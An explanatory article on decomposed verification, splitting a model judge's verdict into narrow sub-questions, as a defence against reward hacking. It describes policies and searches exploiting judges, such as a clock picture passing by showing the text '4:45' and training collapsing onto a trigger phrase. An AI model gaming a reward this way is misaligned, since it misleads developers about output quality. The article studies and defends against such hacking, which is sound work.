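# Splitting a Judgement into Sub-Questions as a Defence Against Reward Hacking

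## How model-based scoring works and why it gets exploited

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its measured score without improving the quality that the score stands for, or while lowering that quality. It is hard to avoid on tasks that no program can check. Developers can run tests on code, but they have no comparable check for medical advice, an essay, or a picture that should match its caption, so they use a second model to score these outputs. The model whose outputs they want to improve is called the policy, and the model that scores or checks those outputs is called the judge.

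In single-score judging, the simplest arrangement, the judge answers one question about an output or gives it one overall rating. In decomposed verification, a proposed defence against reward hacking, the judge answers several narrower questions, and a formula combines the answers into one reward. Whether this helps depends on how policies come to exploit a judge.

### From a verdict to a number

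Some judges are reward models, which are language models with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Developers train them on pairs of answers until the answer that people preferred tends to get the higher number. Other judges are general-purpose models that receive the output being judged and a question about it.

A yes/no answer from such a model holds more information than the word itself. Before a language model emits a word, it assigns every candidate word a raw score, the logit. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, give a vision-language model a generated picture and a yes/no question about it, and compute

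reward = sigmoid(logit of "Yes" − logit of "No").

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the result equals the probability of "Yes" when "Yes" and "No" are the only words considered. A logit gap of 2 in favour of "Yes" gives a reward of 0.88, and the same gap in favour of "No" gives 0.12. Two pictures that both get a "Yes" can therefore receive different rewards, and a slight change to a picture produces a slight change in its reward. Many training set-ups discard these differences in degree and use only 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

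### Three ways to optimise against the score

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Gradient-guided search adjusts the output while it is being generated. It suits image generators that start from random noise and clean it up over many steps. Because the judge is a neural network, the search can compute which small changes to the picture would raise the judge's score, and nudge the picture in that direction at each step. A half-finished picture is mostly noise, and a judge's score for noise is worthless, so the method of Sabour and colleagues predicts the finished picture from the current state, scores the prediction, and passes the gradient back to the current state. On a benchmark of 600 prompts, it reached 74.9 percent, compared with 73.8 percent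 for best-of-N, using a third as many network evaluations.

Best-of-N can only pick among outputs that the policy would have produced anyway, whereas a gradient search can create pictures that the generator would almost never produce. This makes gradient search attractive for unusual requests, such as a clock showing exactly 4:45, but it also increases the risk of hacking. Sabour and colleagues warn that their search can exploit the judge, and they had to make the yes/no questions detailed enough to close the loopholes.

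In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method described in *Range-GRPO* (2026), the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If the judge accepts two answers out of eight, those two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6.

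Optimisation pressure is how hard any of these methods selects or trains for a high score. More samples, stronger gradients and longer training all increase it.

### Proxy rewards, and what happens when one pushes on them

The score being optimised is a proxy reward, which stands in for a quality that developers want but cannot compute. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the reward and that quality the proxy gap, and find one in every common training method. A reward model built on human preferences reduces many considerations to one number. An AI judge has blind spots, which carry over into the reward. Even a program that checks final answers ignores how the policy reached them.

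*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward function and a true one are hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is not hackable, because no choice of rooms that earns more proxy reward leaves fewer rooms clean. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

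If policies may randomise freely, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, even if training would never find that change. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It requires the proxy and the true reward to correlate on the behaviour of a base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that policy's level. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large training run in which optimising against a reward model for helpfulness produced reward hacking, and performance on complex reasoning fell.

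The classic measurement of this effect is now history, since it used models of the GPT-3 generation, but its curve still organises the field. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. Its score counted as the truth, the "gold" reward. They trained other reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised a policy against these imitations. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy's outputs have moved from the original policy's. Under best-of-N the gold reward followed

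gold reward = d(α − βd),

where α sets the initial gain and β the damage. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and any pressure beyond that point makes the outputs worse. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of d inside the bracket. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more pressure.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to outputs drifting away from the kind the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and a reward model that has learned this pattern will keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Ordinary noise in the judge does not explain the fall. They show that if the proxy score equals the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation raises the true score less than the proxy score but never lowers it.

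Training the judge on more data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The peak gold reward grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by a factor of only 1.4.

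### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

A judge chosen for its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers can become inaccurate during training, because an earlier policy wrote those answers and optimisation changes what the policy writes. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, 300 of them correct. The judge accepts all 300, but it also accepts 7 of the 700 wrong ones because they begin with a stock phrase that sounds like careful reasoning. Its accuracy is 99.3 percent. If the policy is then trained against this judge and learns to begin every answer with the phrase, its answers will be accepted whether or not they are correct, and the judge will be wrong about most of them.

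The 7 answers are false positives, because the judge accepts them although they fail. A false negative is a good answer that the judge rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

Random errors turn out to be fairly cheap. If a judge's mistakes depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct, they shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by the factor

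J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate),

and learning mostly just slows down. Lv and colleagues, in one of the surveyed experiments, flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still climbed from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9 with clean rewards. Not every model is so tolerant: Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 percent.

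Errors with a trigger can do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues planted a false positive that fired on the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under clean training. When they planted one that fired only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a language-model judge that tended to reward stock openings. By the end, 94 percent of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. Still, a 40 percent error rate lowered accuracy by only four points, while a single trigger word brought it close to zero, and that difference is hard to attribute to the choice of model.

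### Correct answers, accepted errors, and the drift between them

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, turn this into algebra. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on automatic pass/fail checks. The algebra holds for any judge with a yes/no verdict.) Write p_G for the probability that the policy produces a correct answer and p_H for the probability that it produces a hack, a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Assume for now that the judge accepts every correct answer. Then it accepts with probability

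p = p_G + p_H,

and the hacked share of accepted answers is q = p_H / p. The expected reward is p. It depends on the total and not on the split, because an accepted error earns exactly what a correct answer earns.

Correctness is p_G = p(1 − q). Over the course of training it changes at the rate

dp_G/dt = (1 − q)·dp/dt − p·dq/dt.

The first term is the correctness gained as the judge accepts more answers; the second is the correctness lost as the accepted answers shift towards hacks. Correctness therefore falls while reward rises whenever

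p·dq/dt > (1 − q)·dp/dt.

A policy with p = 0.6 and q = 0.3 answers correctly 42 percent of the time. If training raises p to 0.8 while q drifts up to 0.5, the reward rises by a third, but the share of correct answers falls to 40 percent.

Moya and colleagues split the pressure on q into two parts, hack bias and leakage. Hack bias arises because hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more of them there are, the harder training pushes the model towards them. This part never lowers q. Leakage can raise or lower q, because a change to the model that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct answers, or correct answers over hacks. If it favours correct answers over hacks strongly enough, q shrinks even under a flawed judge.

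The outcome depends heavily on how common hacks are at the start. In small simulated decision problems, correctness and reward both improved when hacks initially made up 10 percent of accepted answers. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, much like the gold reward in the 2022 curve. At 50 percent, correctness fell throughout.

The most extreme result came from a test with a language model. The policy had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4 percent of the policy's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Moya and colleagues designed the task to invite hacking and first trained the policy on examples of hacking, so the result shows that drift this large is possible but doesn't measure how large it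 usually is.

No one can spot the drift from the training record alone, either. The prompts, answers and rewards would be the same whichever accepted answers were correct, so a monitor that reads only those cannot tell a clean run from a hacked one. Lowering q requires either outside information about correctness or a change in what the judge accepts. Moya and colleagues tried the first approach, using true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers and a matching correction to the training step, and correctness in the digit task reached 95.2 percent. Splitting the judgement is an attempt at the second.

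The assumption that the judge never rejects a correct answer is optimistic, and a stricter judge is likely to reject more correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, these false negatives remove learning signal rather than reward bad behaviour, which slows training and can lower final performance.

### From fixed rules to rubrics

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that can look up evidence on the web. The researchers broke the requirements for good dialogue into 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice, and asked human raters about each rule separately. They used the ratings to train a model that takes a dialogue and one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. During reinforcement learning, they added the mean of the rule scores to a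 score for general preference. Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. In 2024, OpenAI's rule-based rewards used a language model to answer the narrow questions, grading short statements about a response for use in safety training. In both projects, the developers wrote their rules once and reused them across many prompts. From 2025, researchers began to give each prompt its own rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted, as in the Rubrics as Rewards method.

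## The argument for splitting a judgement

### The 4:45 clock

Sabour and colleagues ran their gradient-guided search on the prompt "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45". A vision-language model judged each picture with one question, "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The reward was the sigmoid of the gap between the model's "Yes" and "No" logits, so any change that made "Yes" more likely raised the reward. The search produced a clock with the text "4:45" on its face and the hands in the wrong place, and the judge gave it a high score.

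A correct picture was hard to reach because the search worked on a distilled version of FLUX.1, an open image generator. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, asked FLUX.1 and three Stable Diffusion models for clocks at stated times, and fewer than 1 percent of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position. FLUX.1's most common readable time was 10:10, the usual pose in watch advertisements. Newer generators do better but still fail often. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 20 current models for three clocks in one picture, and all three were right in 34 percent of the pictures. A search that starts from such a generator needs a lot of optimisation to reach a correct picture, and its gradient doesn't show whether the score rises because the hands moved or because digits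 appeared.

A single yes/no question can fail in robotics as well as with pictures. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model watched a robot attempt an assembly task and returned a binary reward. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

Sabour and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to make the question as long and explicit as possible, ruling out the known cheats. This worked when there were only a few edge cases, but became brittle with four or more conditions. The reward was hard to interpret, and the search settled in local maxima, which are pictures that no small change improves although much better ones exist. The second was to replace the question with several simpler ones and add up their scores. This required several judge calls per picture, but they found it more robust in practice.

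The remark about four conditions applies to the long single question, not to decomposed verification. Sabour and colleagues do not say how many sub-questions can usefully be added together. They also report no failure rates for either remedy, so the comparison rests on their experience and a few pictures. This evidence makes the idea worth testing but does not settle whether it works.

Progress with the long question plausibly stalled because meeting one more condition may hardly change the reward. Suppose the question lists four conditions and a picture meets two of them. The right answer is "No", and it is still "No" once the picture meets a third. A sum of four separate scores, one per condition, would rise by almost a full point.

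*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes a related argument about judges that compare two answers. Let Δ be the gap between the answers on one criterion. A judge that compares them on everything at once responds only to αΔ + Z, where α is that criterion's weight and Z is the contribution of all the others. If verdicts follow a logistic curve and the answers are close on the criterion, an overall verdict carries at most α² times as much information about Δ as a verdict on that criterion alone. With four equally weighted criteria, that is at most a sixteenth as much. Separate questions can therefore guide a search better, but this does not make them harder to exploit, because a judge with a loophole in every question would guide the search into the loopholes just as efficiently.

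### Checking the three questions by hand

Sabour and colleagues list the three sub-questions behind their successful 4:45 clock. None of them is quite right.

| Sub-question | Correct position at 4:45 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the hour hand pointing between 4 and 5?" | Three quarters of the way from 4 to 5 | Every other position between the two numerals also passes |
| "Is the minute hand pointing at 9?" | On the 9 | The wording sets no tolerance, so a hand at 44 minutes might pass |
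| "Is the second hand pointing at 12?" | On the 12 | A correct clock without a second hand might fail |

The hour hand moves 30 degrees per hour, so at 4:45 it should be 142.5 degrees clockwise from the 12. The question accepts any angle from 120 to 150 degrees. A picture with the hour hand just past the 4 and the minute hand on the 9 therefore passes, even though a working clock never shows that combination.

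People use this relation between the hands when they read a clock. *It's About Time* (2021), which introduced a model for reading clocks in photographs, describes a clock at 10:31 whose hands were about the same length. The model swapped the hands and read 6:51. A person can rule that out because the hour hand would be close to the 7 at 6:51, but the hand the model took for the hour hand was close to the 6. Separate questions about each hand don't test whether the two positions are consistent with each other.

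Swapped hands also occur in generated pictures. Güzelant and colleagues trained a generator specifically to draw clocks, and it sometimes got both angles right but swapped the hour and minute hands. If the judge mistakes the long hand for the hour hand, it will answer "Yes" to both questions.

None of the three questions forbids writing either, so the text "4:45" could stay on the clock face without lowering the picture's score. *PDA* (2026), a defence for vision-language models against manipulated images, also splits questions into sub-questions. Its instructions call for several questions on each key attribute and, where they apply, negative questions, meaning ones whose right answer is "No". The clock list has no negative questions, such as "Is there any text on the clock face?"

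A search could exploit these gaps, but Sabour and colleagues do not report that theirs did. Their search used these questions and produced a clock that showed the right time. A flawed list of questions can be good enough for a particular generator and amount of optimisation pressure.

### Four premises

Behind the clock example is a general argument for decomposed verification, which needs four premises:

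1. Accuracy: the judge makes fewer exploitable errors on narrow questions than on the broad question they replace.
2. Independence: an output that fools the judge on one question does not thereby fool it on the rest.
3. Aggregation: the total reward is high only if nearly all the criteria pass.
4. Coverage: an output that meets every criterion is what the developer wanted.

If all four hold, a policy or a search can earn a high reward only by producing what the developer wanted, apart from rare accidents.

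To see why the argument needs all of them, consider how an unwanted output could earn a high reward. The judge may have answered "No" on something important while the total came out high anyway, which is a failure of aggregation. The judge may have answered "Yes" on a criterion that the output does not meet, which accuracy and independence should make rare. Or every "Yes" may be correct and the output still not be what the developer wanted, which is a failure of coverage. There is no other possibility, so

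P(hack) ≤ P(high total despite an important "No") + P(at least one false "Yes") + P(all criteria met, output unwanted),

where each probability is the chance that an output earns a high reward in that way. Because the terms add, strength in one place cannot make up for weakness in another. A perfect judge does nothing about a missing criterion, and a complete list does nothing about a judge that misreads clocks. Optimisation makes this worse, since it shifts outputs towards whichever route is open.

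On the engineering side, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends preferring criteria that are easy to verify, showing the judge only the evidence each criterion requires, and keeping the criteria distinct when combining their scores. These principles roughly match the requirements of accuracy, independence and aggregation, but none of them addresses what the list of criteria leaves out.

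### When the judge's answers are wrong

A narrow question helps the judge if it removes a step at which the judge tends to go wrong. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (2026), a personal blog's account of trials with two Claude models, offers only a small illustration. Both models read 7:45 as 8:45, even when the hands were easy to tell apart, apparently because they took the numeral nearest to the hour hand. A question such as whether the hour hand is between 4 and 5 avoids this error because the judge doesn't have to name the hour.

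In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, by now an old model, 150 clocks with unusually thin, arrow-tipped hands. It confused the hands on 45 of them, with an average error of 2.8 hours. On the 99 clocks where it clearly told the hands apart, the average error was 15 minutes. When shown only an hour hand, the model estimated its angle to within 6.5 degrees on average, or 8.1 degrees if the hand had the unusual shape.

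So the model could locate a single hand fairly well, and most of the error came from deciding which hand was which. Splitting the question still leaves the judge with that decision, because it must pick out the hour hand on a complete clock before it can say where the hand points. The smaller error in locating a hand also matters. At 4:45 the hour hand is only 7.5 degrees short of the 5, so a judge with GPT-4.1's precision would sometimes place it past the 5 and reject a correct clock.

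Clock reading has improved quickly since then. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that the best score on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, rose from 13.3 to 66.7 percent in a year, compared with 89.1 percent for people. But the accuracy premise is about exploitable errors, which an average score does not measure. Suppose each of the three questions has its own small loophole, unrelated to the others. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, each step of a gradient search can move the picture towards all three loopholes at once.

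Independence between the judge's errors matters most when an output fails several criteria. Suppose a clock shows 10:10, both hands are in the wrong place, and the judge wrongly answers "Yes" to each hand's question 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the clock passes both questions 1 percent of the time. If the same feature of the picture causes both errors, it passes 10 percent of the time, and the second question adds no protection. If only the minute hand is wrong, one false "Yes" is enough for the clock to pass, whether or not the errors are independent.

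*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works out when several partial checks beat one complete check. The error bounds of the partial checks multiply, so a series of fairly weak checks can be stricter than a single strong one. But correct work also has to pass every check. If three checks each pass a correct output 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three pass it only 86 percent of the time.

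The text on the clock face could make the three questions less independent, because a judge that reads "4:45" could infer all three answers without looking at the hands. Judges have this kind of weakness. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 images of objects with misleading words on or near them, and found that the words substantially lowered the accuracy of vision-language models, although less so in models with a larger language component. Sabour and colleagues do not report how their judge answered the three questions about the picture with the text on it, a simple test that would have shown whether the questions failed together.

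Asking one model three questions is a weak way to get independent answers. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks a solution as a series of rewriting steps with two judges that assess the solution as a whole. For each pair of methods, both were wrong on 14 to 36 percent of the problems that at least one of them got wrong. For 13 of the 15 problems in question, at least one method was right. But these methods examined solutions in different ways, whereas the clock questions differ only in wording and go to the same judge with the same picture.

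A more structured format can make reward hacking worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a step-by-step format as an alternative to its ordinary single-policy set-up. Compared with the ordinary set-up, accuracy improved less at first and reward hacking eventually became more severe. A step-by-step format is not the same as a list of separate criteria, but the result is a reason not to assume that any division of the work makes a judge safer.

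### When the answers are right but the reward is wrong

Even if the judge answers every question correctly, the sum that Sabour and colleagues used can rank pictures badly. One picture might score 0.95 each for the hour and second hands but 0.05 for the minute hand, for a total of 1.95. Another might score 0.6 on all three, for a total of 1.8. The search would pick the first picture, although its minute hand is plainly wrong. Multiplying the scores would reverse the order.

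This matters less if the search can get close to the maximum of 3, because only a picture that does well on every question scores that high. The danger is greatest when one condition is much harder than the rest and the search stalls before meeting it. The best picture it can find is then a clock with two good hands, which still gets two thirds of the full reward when the scores are summed.

Some questions also depend on others. Asking where the second hand points makes no sense if the clock has none, and a judge that answers anyway may be looking at the wrong hand. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for image generators that splits a prompt into yes/no questions, about 30 each for the hardest prompts. When a picture fails one question, every question that depends on it also counts as "No", so a picture without a dog gets no credit for the dog's colour. The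 same rule would deny the clock a point for a missing second hand. It would also penalise a good clock that never had one, so a better aggregation rule cannot fix a criterion that should not have been on the list.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives a precise form of what a good list would have to achieve. It splits a claim G into sub-claims that are "individually necessary and jointly sufficient", so that

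G ≡ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₘ,

which means that G is true exactly when all the sub-claims are true. Its example is a coding agent that has to fix a bug. The claim that the agent succeeded splits into two parts: the bug is gone, and the fix introduced no new defects. Without the second part, an agent could pass by removing the bug and breaking something else.

Coverage is the "jointly sufficient" half of this condition. The clock list fails it, because a clock with its hour hand just past the 4 would pass, though at 4:45 the hand should be near the 5. The list also fails the other half, because a clock can show 4:45 without a second hand. Anyone can find these faults in a minute by sketching the clock, but there is no such exercise for an essay or a medical answer, and theory offers little help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers to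 guarantee that splitting a claim into small parts preserves its truth.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separated the judge's errors from the rubric's faults in medical and science tasks. Stronger judges substantially reduced exploitation but did not end it. Even with them, training made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and evaluators who scored the answers without the rubric found that overall quality fell.

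Tightening the list can also make the judge's work harder. The obvious fix for the hour-hand question is to ask whether the hand is three quarters of the way from 4 to 5. That would exclude the impossible clock, but the judge would have to tell 142.5 degrees from, say, 135, a difference about as large as GPT-4.1's average error on a single hand. The looser question is easier to answer correctly because it requires less precision.

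## Are narrow questions judged more accurately?

The accuracy premise is the easiest of the four to test, because a researcher can give the same judge one broad question and a list of narrow ones, then compare both results with human verdicts. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, that checklists of separately verifiable items consistently outperform reward models that return one number. Direct tests of judging accuracy are much less consistent. In some, splitting the question brought judges' verdicts much closer to human ones, but in one it made a judge less accurate than chance.

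### What counts as an atomic criterion

Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall judgement. With an analytic rubric, the judge scores each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and style. An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a minimal yes/no proposition, so the judge doesn't have to rate degree.

A compound criterion, the opposite of an atomic one, contains several conditions that must all hold. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) treat a criterion as not atomic if it bundles requirements that a grader could score separately and has no rule for partial credit. Their example of a bad criterion awards 10 points if a summary is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging".

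One of their good examples starts from an instruction to return only valid JSON (a standard text format for data) containing a name, stored as text, and an age, stored as a whole number. "Did the answer follow the instruction?" would be a compound criterion. Their rubric splits it into four:

- The output is valid JSON (3 points).
- It has exactly the two required fields (2 points).
- The name is text and the age is a whole number (2 points).
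- Nothing surrounds the JSON (1 point).

Strictly, the third item is still compound, since an answer could get the name right and the age wrong.

For pictures, software can do the splitting. TIFA, a method from 2023, uses a language model to turn an image prompt into questions and a vision model to answer them about the picture. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) gives the questions more structure. It breaks the prompt into atomic propositions of four kinds (entities, attributes, relationships and properties of the whole picture), writes a question for each, and records which propositions depend on which. The prompt "a watercolour of a red bicycle leaning against a white wall" would split like this:

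| Kind | Question | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | Is it a watercolour? | – |
| Entity | Is there a bicycle? | – |
| Entity | Is there a wall? | – |
| Attribute | Is the bicycle red? | The bicycle |
| Attribute | Is the wall white? | The wall |
| Relationship | Is the bicycle leaning against the wall? | The bicycle and the wall |

The method aims for questions that are atomic, don't repeat each other, have valid dependencies and together cover the whole prompt. But even questions that cover the whole prompt can miss requirements it leaves unstated. For example, a prompt asking for a bicycle usually doesn't specify two wheels, so no question checks for them.

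### Checklists compared with ratings

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models, all now old, as judges. Each judge rated texts on a numerical scale, using prompts from an earlier method called G-Eval, and also answered a checklist of yes/no questions about the same texts. People chose what the checklist should cover and wrote the first questions, which GPT-4o then expanded and filtered. The checklist score was the share of "yes" answers. The texts were 1,600 summaries and a set of dialogue responses that people had already rated for qualities such as coherence.

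The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings for six of the judges, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

| Judge | Summaries, rating | Summaries, checklist | Dialogue, rating | Dialogue, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
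| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The checklist beat G-Eval's ratings for all 12 judges on summaries and for 10 of them on dialogue. But judges that were already good at rating gained very little. The checklist also lost in a few cases to a second rating method, in which the judge writes an explanation before giving a number.

The larger effect was on agreement between judges. Across all 12 models, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on summaries. A checklist score therefore depends less on the choice of judge, but judges that agree can still all be wrong.

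Lee and colleagues also asked three people to fill in the checklist for 20 summaries. Their scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings. So even when people answer the narrow questions, the total only roughly matches people's overall opinion, and a better judge would not close that gap. Twenty summaries is a small sample, though, and some of the gap may come from disagreement between raters.

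A rubric's content matters more than its form. *RubricBench* (2026) varied only the source of the rubric. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini judged 40.2 percent of cases correctly and DeepSeek-v3.2 38.8 percent. Rubrics that the models wrote themselves added about 6 and 19 points respectively, and the best set-up reached 84.9 percent with human-written rubrics. The gap between model-written and human-written rubrics was widest on safety, where accuracy was 25 to 30 percent with the models' own rubrics and over 90 percent with human ones, which spelled out when a model should refuse.

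This result is weaker evidence for splitting than it looks, because a human-written rubric both divides the judgement and gives the judge information it lacked or would not have taken into account. A test of splitting alone would give the judge the same human-written requirements in a single question.

### When a rubric makes the judge worse

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a bad rubric can lower a judge's accuracy. The judges chose the better answer in each of 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and about 10,200 pairs from PPE, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

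| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined by recursive decomposition | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

A rubric that the model wrote from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by almost 13 points, to below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The criteria must often have favoured the worse answer, or both answers earned the same total and the tie counted as an error. Rubrics from a model that had seen sample answers gave GPT-4o much higher accuracy on JudgeBench, but in the other three columns they were still slightly worse than no rubric.

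Their remedy, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts from eight sample answers to the prompt. A language model proposes criteria, and whenever more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones, because a criterion that most answers meet cannot distinguish between them. The procedure discards any criterion that ranks a weak model's answers above a strong model's or overlaps with one already on the list. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria rose from 7.4 to about 20.

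Shen and colleagues justify the filters with a bound on the probability of a wrong verdict:

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−R/2).

In the simple case of m equally weighted criteria,

R = mμ² / (σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]).

Here μ is a criterion's edge (how strongly its verdicts favour the better answer), σ² is the variance of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. If ρ is 0.2, going from 7 criteria to 20 raises R by only 31 percent, and no number of criteria can raise it above μ²/(ρσ²). The bound also requires every criterion to have a positive edge. A criterion that favours the worse answer shifts the total towards that answer, which fits the results for rubrics written from the prompt alone.

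The refined lists depend a good deal on the sample answers, half of which came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all the sample answers came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 62.3 percent instead of 73.3 percent. As with the human-written rubrics, much of the gain seems to come from the information the list gives the judge.

### Splitting claims in fact-checking

Fact-checkers were splitting claims before rubrics became common in training. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that when a claim is checked whole, strong evidence for two of its parts can outweigh a contradiction in the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this pattern among its own system's mistakes, where the checker accepted compound claims on partial evidence because the splitting step had left them whole. Judges make the same mistake with compound criteria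 during training.

Splitting often fails to help. *MiniCheck* (2024) broke claims into two to four facts each and found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found that the effect depends on how good the checker already is. Splitting 382 claims from Wikipedia into about four pieces each raised the balanced accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8 to 56.9 percent, where guessing scores 50. The much stronger checker from *MiniCheck* fell from 80.0 to 71.1 percent.

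They explain this as a trade-off. A checker that reads the whole claim is right with probability

A(whole) × (1 − e),

where e is the chance that the search for evidence goes wrong. After a split the probability is

A(part) × (1 − E),

where E covers errors in the splitting and in all the separate searches. Suppose the searches never fail. If splitting raises a strong checker's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, it pays only while E stays below 6 percent. A weak checker that goes from 55 to 70 percent can tolerate 21 percent.

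Splitting a response more finely adds more errors. When GPT-4o-mini checked 184 ChatGPT responses, splitting each into about five pieces raised balanced accuracy from 65.3 to 67.3 percent, but splitting each into nearly nine lowered it to 57.9 percent. In another test, on 3,000 combinations of sentences, the best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences.

Some of this loss is avoidable. When Hu and colleagues had a model review and repair the nine-piece splits, accuracy rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking veterinary answers, reports faults in 11 of 120 splits checked by hand. Repairing those 11 changed their scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. The splitting step is probably a smaller problem now than in 2024.

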